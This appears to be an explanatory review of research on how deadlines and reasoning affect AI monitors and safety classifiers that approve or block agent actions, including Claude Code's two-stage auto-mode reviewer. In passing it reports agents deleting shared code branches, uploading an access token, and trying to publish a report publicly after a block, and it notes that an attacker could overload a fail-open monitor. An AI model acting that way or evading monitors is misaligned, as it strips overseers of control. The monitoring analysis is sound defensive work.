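*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) measured how a time limit on the whole review changes a language model's verdicts. In the simulated laboratory, a model accepts or rejects samples of material while the production process keeps running. If the model answers late, the system rejects the sample.

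Accepting or rejecting samples under an enforced deadline works like an approval gate that fails closed. Accepting a sample corresponds to approving an agent's action, and rejecting it corresponds to blocking the action. A rejected good sample is therefore a false positive, and an accepted bad sample is a miss.

### The task and its correct answers

The samples come from two simulated processes, drawing optical fibre and making quantum dots (tiny semiconductor particles). Each sample's quality depends on how far the process setting, x, lies from an unknown best setting, z:

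quality = 0.98 exp[−r(x − z)²]

A sample is good if its quality is at least 0.8. The best setting has 21 possible values, and r, which controls how sharply quality falls off, has two. All 42 combinations are equally likely. The model receives one, three or five noisy measurements of the quality and of the distance to the best setting.

Because the researchers wrote these rules, they can calculate p, the exact probability that a sample is good given its measurements. Accepting a good sample earns one point, accepting a bad one loses one point, and rejecting earns nothing. The system also deducts 0.0001 points for removing any sample. Accepting is therefore worth 2p − 1 points more than rejecting on average, so the best policy accepts whenever p is above one half. Most gates for AI agents would penalise a miss more heavily than a false positive.

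Most of the experiments used Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest of the Anthropic models in the study. For direct verdicts, the researchers switched off its thinking. For reasoned verdicts, they let it think first at the lowest effort setting. The model chose how much thinking to write and often wrote none.

In one recorded case, a single fibre measurement made it almost certain that the sample was good (p = 0.9998). The model rejected the sample when it answered directly, which took 0.9 seconds, but accepted it when it reasoned first, which took 3.7 seconds. With a limit of 2.1 seconds, the system rejected the sample in both modes. With a limit of 60 seconds, a new reasoned verdict took 5.2 seconds and the system accepted the sample.

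### What a two-second limit took away

In the main deadline experiment, both modes judged 600 new samples under each of five time limits, and a simulator scored the action the system finally took.

| Time limit | Reasoned verdicts on time | Advantage of reasoned over direct verdicts (points per sample) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 seconds | 54.5% | 0.005 |
| 4 seconds | 85.0% | 0.062 |
| 6 seconds | 97.2% | 0.105 |
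| 10 seconds | 99.8% | 0.098 |
| 60 seconds | 100% | 0.123 |

At the shortest limit, 2.1 seconds, 98.8% of direct verdicts and more than half of reasoned verdicts arrived in time. Even so, this limit removed about 96% of reasoning's advantage. The advantage was 0.118 smaller at 2.1 seconds than at 60 seconds, with a confidence interval from 0.065 to 0.172.

A second version of the experiment started the clock when the measurement became available, as a real laboratory would. Preparing each request and spacing it from the previous one took a median of 4.6 seconds. As a result, at least 96.5% of verdicts in each mode missed the 2.1-second limit, and a faster model would have made almost no difference.

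In the 60-second results from this version, the direct verdicts accepted 61 of the 600 samples, of which 40 were good. The scores imply that the reasoned verdicts accepted 125, of which 115 were good. Reasoning therefore prevented 75 wrong rejections and 11 wrong acceptances, so it made the model better at telling good samples from bad, not just more willing to accept. Both modes still rejected too many samples, since accepting was the better choice for 170.

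Barazandeh and colleagues did not detect the same effect in Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more expensive model. Its advantage from reasoning grew by only 0.015 points between 2.1 and 60 seconds, and the interval included zero. In a separate test without deadlines, Sonnet's direct verdicts fell 0.062 points short of the best choice on average, compared with 0.268 for Haiku's direct verdicts and 0.057 for its reasoned ones. Reasoning may have had little left to improve in Sonnet, but the researchers did not test this.

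Time limits can also hurt agents that carry out whole tasks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a simulated phone whose clock kept running while they thought. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort completed none of the time-sensitive tasks, but 34.4% when the researchers stopped counting its thinking time. Claude Sonnet 4, which was faster, went from 8.1% to 26.7% with the same change. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be quicker.

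### Why the on-time rate and average value don't multiply

An operator can predict a monitor's performance under a deadline by multiplying the average value of its verdicts without a limit by the share that would arrive in time, but only if late verdicts are worth as much on average as punctual ones.

Let π be the share of verdicts that are usable, meaning properly formed and naming an available action. Let t be the share of usable verdicts that arrive in time, and let v_on and v_late be the average gains over the default from on-time and late verdicts. The average gain over all usable verdicts is t·v_on + (1 − t)·v_late, so multiplying gives

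predicted gain = πt[t·v_on + (1 − t)·v_late]

Only the on-time verdicts take effect, however:

delivered gain = πt·v_on

The difference between the two is the error:

error = πt(1 − t)(v_late − v_on)

In the researchers' example, every verdict is usable and half arrive in time. On-time verdicts gain 0.05 and late ones would gain 0.35, for an average of 0.2. The predicted gain is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, but the delivered gain is only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The gap between the two is 0.075, which matches the formula's result of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3.

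The same problem affects estimates of recall at a gate that fails open. Suppose 80% of reviews of dangerous actions finish in time, and the monitor would block 70% of the actions in those reviews and 95% in the slower ones. Its recall without a limit is 75%. Multiplying that by the 80% completion rate gives an estimate of 60%, but the actual recall under the limit is 70% of 80%, or 56%.

To measure the error in practice, the researchers collected one direct and one reasoned verdict on each of 1,200 new samples, with 60 seconds allowed. They then used the recorded arrival times to see which verdicts would have met shorter limits. This kept the verdicts the same at every limit, whereas the deadline experiment had used a new verdict for each limit, so its results could partly reflect different verdicts.

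With a 2.1-second deadline, 45% of reasoned verdicts were on time. These gained an average of 0.051 points over rejection, while the late ones would have gained 0.251. Multiplying the on-time share by the average gain across all verdicts predicts a gain of 0.073 points per sample, but the actual gain was 0.023. Part of this gap comes from mixing different kinds of sample, such as those with one measurement and those with five. Predicting within groups of similar samples lowered the figure to 0.047, still about twice the actual gain.

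Direct verdicts delivered about 0.049 points, more than reasoned verdicts did under this limit. When the researchers repeated the exercise on 300 new samples, late reasoned verdicts were again worth more than on-time ones (0.206 against 0.066), and multiplying again overstated reasoning's advantage. But this time reasoned verdicts delivered 0.025 points more than direct ones, with an interval that included zero. The bias in the prediction seems consistent, but it remains uncertain which mode is better at 2.1 seconds.

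### Late approvals become false positives

If the default is to reject, a verdict can improve on it only by accepting. Of the 1,200 reasoned verdicts, 231 accepted the sample, and 186 of these came after the 2.1-second limit. Their average gain implies that about 175 of the 186 samples were good. The limit therefore caused about 175 false positives and prevented about 11 misses.

The same calculation gives the expected results of the acceptances that did arrive in time:

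| Mode under the 2.1-second limit | Good samples accepted | Bad samples accepted (misses) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84 | 26 |
| Reasoned | 36 | 9 |

The direct mode does better if misses and false positives are penalized equally. If a miss were more than about 2.8 times as bad as a false positive, and the verdicts stayed the same, the reasoned mode would do better because the default rejects so many samples that mode would have approved. Above a ratio of about four, rejecting every sample without asking a model would be better still. A gate that rejects samples when time runs out can therefore appear safe under a tight limit while the monitor contributes very little.

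The researchers also rescored the same verdicts, counting every late answer as an acceptance. The prompt did not mention the default, so this change could not have affected the model's answers. Under the new rule, 471 late rejections became acceptances, and the published scores imply that more than 400 of those samples were bad. The direct mode's lead in this set of samples grew from 0.025 to 0.222 points per sample. In the smaller repeat, the reasoning mode went from leading by 0.025 to trailing by 0.265.

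Changing the default also changed the error from multiplying averages. At 4 and 6 seconds, this method now understated reasoning's advantage because late verdicts were more often acceptances, which matched the new default. At 2.1 seconds, the two sets of samples gave different results. An operator who switches a gate from failing closed to failing open therefore can't reuse the old estimate of a slower monitor's benefit. The choice between failing closed and failing open also matters for coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex.

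### Which cases run late

The model's verdicts were late mainly when it had written a lot of reasoning. Of the verdicts with no written reasoning, 97% met the 2.1-second limit, but they gained only 0.049 points on average. Most of them rejected the sample, as the default would have done. Verdicts with more than 400 tokens (word pieces) of reasoning gained 0.526 points on average, but none arrived in time, so the system discarded them.

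This doesn't prove that writing more caused the larger gains, since the samples that called for more thought may also have offered more to gain. When the researchers compared samples for which p was similarly far from one half, late verdicts still gained 0.194 points more than on-time ones. Close decisions are therefore less likely to explain the whole gap, but the samples may differ in other ways.

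A comparison of four Anthropic models tested the link between response time and difficulty more directly. The researchers sorted decisions by difficulty using two rules of thumb. One accepts a sample if its latest quality reading is at least 0.8, and the other accepts it if the average of its readings is at least 0.8. A decision was easy if both rules gave the right answer, conflicting if only one did, and hard if neither did. Claude Opus 5.5's median response time rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 on hard ones, and Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 1.3 to 10.2. Opus chose correctly on 88% of the hard decisions, but seldom within 2.1 seconds. Within that time, no model scored more than 0.044 points per hard decision, compared with 0.422 for the exact calculation.

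Haiku did not fit this pattern. With reasoning allowed, it got 28% of the hard decisions right, and its median time on them was only 1.3 seconds, slightly less than on easy ones. It was slowest on the conflicting decisions. Difficulty seems to slow a model only if the model detects it. Otherwise, the model may give a wrong answer well within the limit. A low timeout rate is therefore weak evidence that a monitor can handle its hardest cases.

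The best model also depended on the time limit. At 2.1 seconds, Sonnet's direct verdicts scored highest, at 0.284 points per decision. Opus scored only 0.047, down from 0.454 with no limit. An operator who chose a monitor by its untimed accuracy would have picked Opus and lost most of the value of its verdicts at 2.1 seconds. From 4 seconds onwards, a faster, more expensive version of Opus was best.

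### Busy servers

Even on the same cases, a monitor can miss its deadline because other requests are using its server. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a single graphics processor with a 45-second limit. Each test sent a burst of requests at once, and six of them counted towards the results. When the burst grew from 8 requests to 56, the share of reasoned verdicts that were usable and on time fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. The average arrival time of reasoned verdicts rose from 39 to 87 seconds. Direct verdicts also slowed, from 2.6 to 14.2 seconds, but all met the limit.

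The server's total output tripled, from 140 to 438 tokens per second, so monitoring throughput alone would have shown an improvement even though the model wrote each reasoned verdict at about half the previous speed. Writing took up 40 of the 48 extra seconds, and waiting for the first token took up only about 7. The time limit allowed roughly 1,500 tokens under the lighter load but only about 600 under the heavier one, and the median reasoned verdict was about 1,260 tokens long.

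An attacker might deliberately try to cause such a surge at a gate that fails open. Direct verdicts would be much harder to delay this way because they were only seven tokens long.

These bursts were more demanding than normal traffic. In an earlier test, with up to 56 simulated laboratories making direct decisions at their natural pace, the same processor had spare capacity. Haiku ran on Anthropic's servers, and its median response time did not rise when the researchers increased the rate from one request every two seconds to five per second. Operators would need to test their own systems at their busiest times.

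### Requesting both verdicts at once

A system can request a direct verdict and a reasoned verdict at the same time. It uses the reasoned verdict if that arrives by the deadline, the direct verdict if only that is ready, and the default if neither is. Barazandeh and colleagues applied this rule to the recorded verdicts from their main deadline experiment. Averaged over the five limits, the rule scored 0.0077 points per sample more than whichever single mode was better at each limit, with an interval from 0.0013 to 0.0123. It cost 1.78 times as much as the reasoned mode alone.

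Nearly all of the gain came at the short limits. At 2.1 seconds the rule scored 0.052, compared with 0.035 for the better single mode, and at 10 and 60 seconds it gained nothing. The benefit is small because the direct verdict helps only when the reasoned verdict is late and the direct one is better than the default. Haiku's direct verdicts usually rejected the sample anyway. A live test on 600 new samples at 2.1 and 4 seconds gave a gain of 0.0125, but the interval just included zero.

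A monitor's direct verdict may be more useful if it can draw on the unfinished reasoning from a review that missed the deadline. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built an agent for simple video games that ran two models together. One planned at length, while the other read the partial plan and chose a move before each deadline. If an agent had no move ready, the game used a default. When the researchers cut the time per move to an eighth, the combined agent's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58, while the score of an agent that only planned fell from 0.92 to 0.05.

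### Making a model finish in time

Another approach is to force a verdict shortly before the limit. In *Answer Delivery Under a Shared Token Budget*, Chang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 100 school maths problems, with at most 2,048 tokens for each problem. One model returned no usable answer on 14 problems and the other on 12. When the researchers inserted the words "Final answer" with 64 tokens remaining, both models answered every problem, getting 8 of those 14 and 7 of those 12 right. For a gate, this would replace some timeouts with verdicts based on unfinished reasoning. Whether those verdicts would be better than the default depends on their accuracy, and success on maths problems is weak evidence of that.

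A model may keep reasoning after it is cut off. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025), some models continued reasoning inside their final answers, which grew up to ten times longer than normal. When asked to answer faster instead, some models abandoned their reasoning almost immediately on hard problems, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. A hurried monitor might likewise return a verdict on time without finishing its review.

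Models also differ in how well they follow instructions about time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work for a set period, from about a minute to several days. GPT-6 Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 by a factor of 2.9. On the shortest request for each task, Fable exceeded the requested time in 79% of cases. These were long tasks rather than quick verdicts, but the results suggest that telling a model its time limit is a poor substitute for enforcing it. In the laboratory study, telling Haiku and Opus the real deadline changed the delivered value by no more than about 0.02 points, although the intervals included changes of up to 0.048.

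*Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) discusses starting the computation before all the evidence has arrived. A monitor could, for instance, read the conversation while the agent is still preparing its action. This gives the monitor more time, but it may have to redo some work if the action differs from what it predicted.

Training has produced more promising results, but so far only in games. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model to play Frogger and Snake while the game kept moving, and gradually shortened the time for each move. Cutting the limit from 400 tokens to 50 reduced this model's reward by 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on new ones. A model trained without time limits lost at least 97%. A monitor's performance under a deadline may therefore depend partly on whether it was trained under one.

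## Safety classifiers with and without time to reason

Claude Haiku 5.5 judged the laboratory samples better when it could reason first, so a limit that cut off its reasoning made its decisions worse. More time doesn't help every monitor. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) studied classifiers, which sort text into two groups such as safe and unsafe. Reasoning usually made them more accurate overall, but when false positives had to be very low, they caught fewer unsafe texts with reasoning than without it.

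### Two tasks, two ways of answering

In the first task, a model had to detect unsafe text, which could be a user's request or another model's reply. In the second, it read a question, a reference text and an answer, and decided whether the reference text supported the answer. The researchers used nine public test sets for the first task and six for the second, including sets on medicine and finance.

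The researchers tested five general-purpose models, three built to reason, and three with extra training for one of the tasks, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered directly in one condition and wrote out its reasoning first in the other. Neither condition had a time limit, so the results show how reasoning affects verdicts, separately from the problem of late answers.

To get a score, they began the model's answer for it, stopped just before the label, and read the probabilities of the two possible labels. If "Unsafe" has a probability of 0.6 and "Safe" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. For reasoned verdicts, they did the same after the model finished reasoning.

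By default, a classifier flags a text if its score is above 0.5. An operator who wants fewer false positives can raise this threshold. If the limit is 1% and there are 1,000 harmless texts, at most ten of them can score above the threshold. Recall at 1% false positives is the share of unsafe texts that score above that threshold. It depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them doesn't change it.

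### Recall when false positives must be rare

The clearest result came from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that the researchers had trained on safety examples with written reasoning. At the default threshold, its accuracy was 80.6% with reasoning and 76.9% without. When false positives were held to a fixed rate, it performed better without reasoning.

| Limit on false positives | Recall, direct verdicts | Recall, reasoned verdicts |
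|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.8% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| 3% | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| 5% | 62.6% | 46.0% |

At the default threshold, verdicts reached after reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. At those rates, a gate reviewing 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, would wrongly block about 15,300 harmless ones. Limiting the false positive rate to 1% would reduce the wrongly blocked actions to 999, but the gate would stop only 14 of the 100 dangerous actions with reasoning and 40 without.

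Even the gain in accuracy depends partly on the default threshold of 0.5. Chegini and colleagues also report a measure that doesn't depend on any threshold, the chance that a random unsafe text scores higher than a random safe one. It was 0.855 with reasoning and 0.884 without, so reasoning made this classifier slightly worse at ranking the texts, although 0.5 was a better threshold for the reasoned scores. An operator who skips reasoning might recover much of the lost accuracy by moving the threshold.

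Before its extra training, the same Llama model at the 1% limit caught 31.8% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 29.5% with it, so most of the gap appeared during training. All eight models without extra training had lower average recall on the safety task when they reasoned, by about 2 to 24 points.

Reasoning was more useful for detecting unsupported answers. Lynx-8B, a model trained for this task, was 83.0% accurate with reasoning and 71.9% without. With false positives limited to 1%, it caught more unsupported answers without reasoning (46.5% against 35.4%), but the two modes were about level at 3%, and reasoning was well ahead at 15%. On a set of questions about Covid-19, reasoning helped even at the 1% limit. The reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, though it made few false positives on that set to begin with.

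Neither task involved an agent's actions. Checking a proposed command against a user's instructions may be more like checking an answer against a reference text than spotting a toxic message. If so, the safety results could overstate the harm that reasoning does to an agent's monitor.

### How reasoning makes mistakes look certain

Chegini and colleagues traced the loss of recall to score polarisation, in which reasoning pushes scores towards 0 or 1. They observed this by stopping a model after each word of its reasoning and reading its score. One harmless message started with a 9% probability of "unsafe", which rose to 99% as the model's reasoning led to the wrong conclusion.

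The average score also rose during reasoning for all the harmless texts that the models flagged. Some of that rise was inevitable because the researchers selected texts with high final scores. The full set of scores is better evidence. With reasoning, most of the trained Llama classifier's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many of its mistakes. Scores given without reasoning were more often between 0.3 and 0.7, and mistakes tended to be less confident.

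Extreme scores do harm only when some harmless texts score as high as the unsafe ones. Suppose a classifier reasons about 1,000 harmless and 1,000 unsafe texts, and gives about 0.99 to 50 of the harmless ones and 800 of the unsafe ones, with the two kinds mixed evenly in the ranking. At the default threshold, it has 5% false positives and 80% recall. To flag only ten harmless texts, the operator has to discard four fifths of these 850 texts, which leaves about 160 unsafe texts and a recall of 16%.

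A direct classifier might flag 100 harmless and 750 unsafe texts at the default threshold, which is worse on both counts. But if 10 of those harmless texts and 400 of the unsafe ones score above 0.7, its recall at 1% false positives is 40%.

The result on XSTest, a set that tests for exaggerated caution, was close to the first case. With reasoning, the trained Llama classifier caught 97.4% of the unsafe replies at the default threshold but none when false positives were limited to 1%. Without reasoning, it caught 78.2% at the 1% limit.

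The normal distributions that d′ assumes also fit these scores badly. The reasoned verdicts' average error rates at the default threshold give a d′ of about 1.8, which predicts a recall of about 29% at a 1% false positive rate, roughly twice the actual recall. An operator therefore can't use a monitor's error rates at a loose threshold to predict how it will perform at a strict one.

### Using both scores

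The simplest fix was to average the direct and reasoned scores. For QwQ-32B on the Covid-19 questions, this raised recall at 1% false positives to 79.2%, higher than either mode alone. Chegini and colleagues found that the average matched or beat the better mode across the sets of unsupported answers. Averaging added little on the safety task, where the five general-purpose models' recall was between 3 points lower and 1 point higher than with direct verdicts.

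Asking the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 worked worse than reading the probabilities. With stated confidence, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without, and it fell to zero on several test sets. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised the recall of its reasoned verdicts on one set from 21.5% to 40.1%, but direct verdicts remained better overall.

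Averaging works only if the model finishes its reasoning before the time limit.

### What a limit takes away

If a time limit forces an operator to drop reasoning, the effect on errors depends on the classifier's threshold. At the default threshold, the trained Llama classifier would lose 3.7 points of accuracy. With false positives held to 1%, its miss rate would fall from 86.2% to 60.0%, still far too high for a classifier that has to stop dangerous actions by itself.

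The operator would also have to set a new threshold. A threshold chosen for reasoned scores might be 0.99, but few direct scores are that high, so keeping it would let nearly everything through. An operator who receives only "allow" or "block" can't set a threshold.

Reasoning can still be worth the extra time for other purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the company's reasoning classifier when high-quality, explainable labels matter more than speed. Reasoning can also clear wrong flags. In one comparison, the untrained Llama model flagged 1,095 safe texts when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it cleared 705 of these and wrongly flagged only 63 others. Its average accuracy on the safety task still fell from 80.0% to 77.7%, so it probably also cleared many unsafe texts. Claude Code's auto mode uses reasoning only to check actions that a quick verdict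 has already flagged.

### Newer and larger models

In the closest follow-up, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same small Llama model twice on the same 127,465 examples, once to write reasoning before its verdict and once to give the verdict alone. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, so reasoning brought no benefit.

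Na also compared recall at 1% false positives and found 44.8% without reasoning and 10.1% with it. Na's figures are similar to those of Chegini and colleagues, but they come from two different kinds of model, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. When Na had the reasoning classifier generate its reasoning again, its majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs, so the verdict seems usually to have been settled before the reasoning began. A swing from 9% to 99% would then be unusual, but a few such cases are enough to sharply reduce recall at a strict false-positive limit. Na suggests that current safety tests may be too easy for reasoning to improve results.

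*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) found the same overconfidence in newer models. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models to moderate content. On the test set from the same source as the training data, the largest model was right 88.8% of the time when trained to reason and 88.1% when trained to answer directly. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 10.7 points with reasoning and 3.9 without. The researchers found that after reasoning, the model's final word repeats the conclusion and carries little information about how doubtful the case was. They reduced the overconfidence by changing the training, without losing accuracy. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate can't be inferred directly from the confidence gap, because an overconfident model can still rank cases well.

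In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured how well models' probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones, using models of up to 32 billion parameters that answer questions about images. Reasoning often made the answers more accurate but worsened this ranking. The effect was stronger in a model trained to reason than in one only asked to. Confidence measured as the share of ten sampled answers that agreed stayed reliable. A monitor could use this measure too, but would have to run each review several times.

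Using a larger model doesn't seem to remove the problem. In Chegini and colleagues' safety tests, the gap in recall at 1% false positives was 12 points for Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and 2 points for the model between them in size. But on unsupported answers, the gap was about 11 points for Lynx-8B and only about 3 for Lynx-70B. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and none of the comparisons at a fixed false-positive rate included a current commercial model.

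Some developers keep the reasoning but stop the model from writing it out. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that reasons in internal numbers instead of words. At 8 billion parameters, it took 57 milliseconds per request, compared with 792 for a classifier with written reasoning, and its F1 score on requests was higher (82.8 against 81.0). *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a speed-up of up to 133 times from a similar method, which can reconstruct a written explanation when someone asks. Operators with a time limit might therefore not have to give up reasoning altogether. We can't tell from these F1 scores whether hidden reasoning also polarises a classifier's scores.

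Harder cases may need a particular kind of reasoning. *ThinkingGuard* (2026) tests hazards that a model has to infer from how the objects in an image relate to each other. A classifier that writes out its reasoning scored only 0.361 on these hazards. *ThinkingGuard* argues for breaking each scene into steps and verifying them, which would presumably take even longer.

### A classifier built for fixed limits

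In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) designed a classifier around limits on both time and false positives. It screens questions in Chinese about law and business compliance before they reach a language model. Many harmless questions in this field mention crimes. For example, a user might ask whether posting a certain slogan would be illegal. Before training on such questions, the main model wrongly flagged 35.7% of the harmless ones.

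The main model is small, with 322 million parameters, and classifies in a single pass without generating any text. After training, it wrongly flagged 1 of 238 harmless questions (0.42%) and caught 363 of 369 violations (98.37%), taking 21.77 milliseconds on average. The false-flag rate is imprecise because it rests on one error, and its 95% interval runs from 0.07% to 2.34%. Chen did not test a version that reasons, so the result shows only that a direct classifier can meet both limits on a narrow task.

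In the full system, a simpler program on an ordinary processor classifies each question first and passes it to the main model if the program's confidence is below 0.70. Chen chose this threshold by penalising false positives more heavily than misses, subject to a limit on average response time. In a live test of 130 questions, the system made one error and averaged 41.63 milliseconds per question, within the 50 milliseconds Chen gives as a typical target.

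The seven questions that the first program passed on to the main model took much longer, about 89 milliseconds each. Under a hard limit of 50 milliseconds, the system would have lost the main model's verdict on these questions, where the first program was uncertain.

The low error rates also depended on the subject. On 2,100 general safety questions, a version with some broader training wrongly flagged 19.84% of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy of 65.05% implies that it caught only about 34% of the unsafe ones. An operator who set the threshold on compliance questions and then used the classifier on other subjects would exceed the false-positive limit many times over, regardless of how fast the classifier was.

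## Claude Code's auto mode: a quick verdict followed by a reasoned one

Chen's classifier for compliance questions uses a slower model when its fast program has low confidence. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs a second check only when its quick verdict is "block". In that check, the model reasons before confirming or lifting the block. A quick approval is final. Anthropic has published error rates for the quick verdict alone and for the two verdicts together, so we can estimate what would happen if a time limit left no room for the reasoning.

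The reviewer belongs to a setting called auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026. Without it, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, many stopped paying close attention to them, and some switched off the prompts. Anthropic's incident log describes one agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

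### Which actions need a verdict

Most actions never reach the classifier, a language model that judges an action before it runs. Claude Code immediately allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching code, and commands that the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule. It also allows edits to files inside the project, since the user can inspect and undo them with version control. The classifier judges the remaining actions, which include most shell commands, web requests, and changes to files outside the project.

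These exemptions save time but leave gaps. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that a narrow rule can let through a destructive option the user didn't anticipate. Users can instead send nearly every shell command to the classifier, but commands that used to run at once then have to wait.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something, and it removes the tool output because an attacker may have planted instructions there. When Anthropic left this material in, the classifier missed more of the dangerous actions in a set of real ones. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the classifier missed even fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

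### One word, then reasoning

In the first stage, the classifier is told to lean towards blocking and answers with a single word. If it answers "block", the same model reads the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully. Only the last instruction changes, so the server can reuse most of its earlier processing.

Auto mode therefore blocks an action only if both stages block it. The second stage never sees the actions that the first one approved, so it can't catch a dangerous action that the first stage missed or block a harmless one that the first stage allowed. Adding the second stage can't raise the false-positive rate or lower the miss rate, however accurate it is.

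Anthropic's March figures follow this pattern.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The final rates are the first stage's rates multiplied by the share of its blocks that the second stage confirms:

false-positive rate = 8.5% × share of wrong blocks confirmed

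hit rate = 93.4% × share of correct blocks confirmed

To end with a 0.4% false positive rate and an 83% hit rate, the second stage must have lifted about 95% of the first stage's wrong blocks and 11% of its correct ones.

With reasoning, d′ rose from about 2.9 to 3.6, and the criterion moved from about −0.07, almost neutral, to 0.85, a clear lean towards approval. The lean follows from the design, but the higher sensitivity depends on the second stage being good at telling wrong blocks from correct ones. A coin toss at that stage would have lifted half of the wrong blocks and half of the correct ones, reducing d′ to about 1.6. If Anthropic had instead made the first stage less cautious until its false positive rate reached 0.4%, the usual bell-curve model predicts a miss rate of about 41%.

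In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

The rules now describe consent in more detail. A request to force-push a particular branch authorises overwriting that branch's history, but a request to "clean up the repo" does not. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, stay blocked whatever the user has said, so an overly generous reading of the user's message can no longer get them approved.

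### How firm the March figures are

The two error rates come from different data sets, so a d′ that combines them is only a rough guide. The harmless cases were ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The dangerous ones came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

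The miss rates are also imprecise because there were only 52 dangerous cases. A rate of 17% corresponds to about nine misses, and the 95% interval for nine out of 52 is roughly 9% to 30%. With false positives at 0.4%, that range puts d′ between 3.2 and 4.0. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.

The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Misses also rose on the 1,000 attempts to leak data that Anthropic generated for the test. Combining those miss rates with the same false-positive rates gives a d′ of about 3.5 for the first stage and 4.2 for both. Many of these attempts were disguised, but they were all synthetic and of one kind.

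### If there were no time for the second verdict

If a hard time limit allowed the one-word verdict but not the reasoning, and that verdict stood, the classifier would wrongly block about 850 of 10,000 harmless actions instead of 40. It would miss about 7 of 100 dangerous actions instead of 17. These estimates are inferred from the March figures, because Anthropic did not test the classifier under a hard time limit.

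In this case, a time limit would reduce sensitivity but also reduce misses. Auto mode uses the extra time to look for reasons to approve an action, so cutting that time short leaves more actions blocked. The luggage screeners in Rieger and colleagues' experiment also lost sensitivity, but they missed more weapons because they tended to approve bags when they ran short of time.

When the second verdict is late, the result depends on what the system does with the flagged action. If the system ran it, the classifier would stop nothing, because the actions the first stage approved and the ones it flagged would both go through. A monitor whose first stage catches 93% of dangerous actions would then have a miss rate of 100%.

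A time limit might also cut off only some of the reasoned verdicts. If it cut off a random half and the first verdict stood in those cases, the false positive rate would be about 4.5% and the miss rate about 12%. But the late cases would probably not be random, because the classifier may write more about actions whose authorisation is unclear. Which error changed more would depend on whether those actions were more often dangerous or harmless.

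Anthropic gave the first stage a cautious instruction because a second stage would follow. A developer who expected the time limit could choose a different instruction. With the same d′ of 2.9, a first stage adjusted to miss 17% of dangerous actions would wrongly block about 2.7% of harmless ones, or 270 out of 10,000. That is far fewer than 850, but nearly seven times as many as with the reasoning.

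Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, says that Anthropic's server can now review actions and that Claude Code denies an action if the server returns no verdict, for example because the check timed out. After ten responses in a row with no verdict, Claude Code can end the agent's turn. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Error reference* describes similar handling of other failures. If the classifier's model was overloaded, Claude Code did not approve the action and told the agent to wait briefly and try again. If the conversation was too long for the classifier to read, Claude Code asked the user.

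The documentation also describes a hard time limit on a human reviewer. When the agent tries to delete something critical, such as the user's home directory, auto mode normally asks the user to approve the command instead of sending it to the classifier. In the terminal, the prompt shows a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code denies the command if nobody answers. Pressing any key stops the countdown, so the limit affects absent users without hurrying those who are reading the prompt. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code immediately denies further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message.

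### What a wrong block costs

After a wrong block, an agent usually has to make one extra attempt. Claude Code tells the agent why the classifier blocked the action and instructs it to find a safer way, which often exists, and not to work around the block. In one of Anthropic's examples, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the agent asked the user what to do.

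A user who wanted the blocked action can mark it for retry in a list of recent denials, or name it explicitly in the next message.

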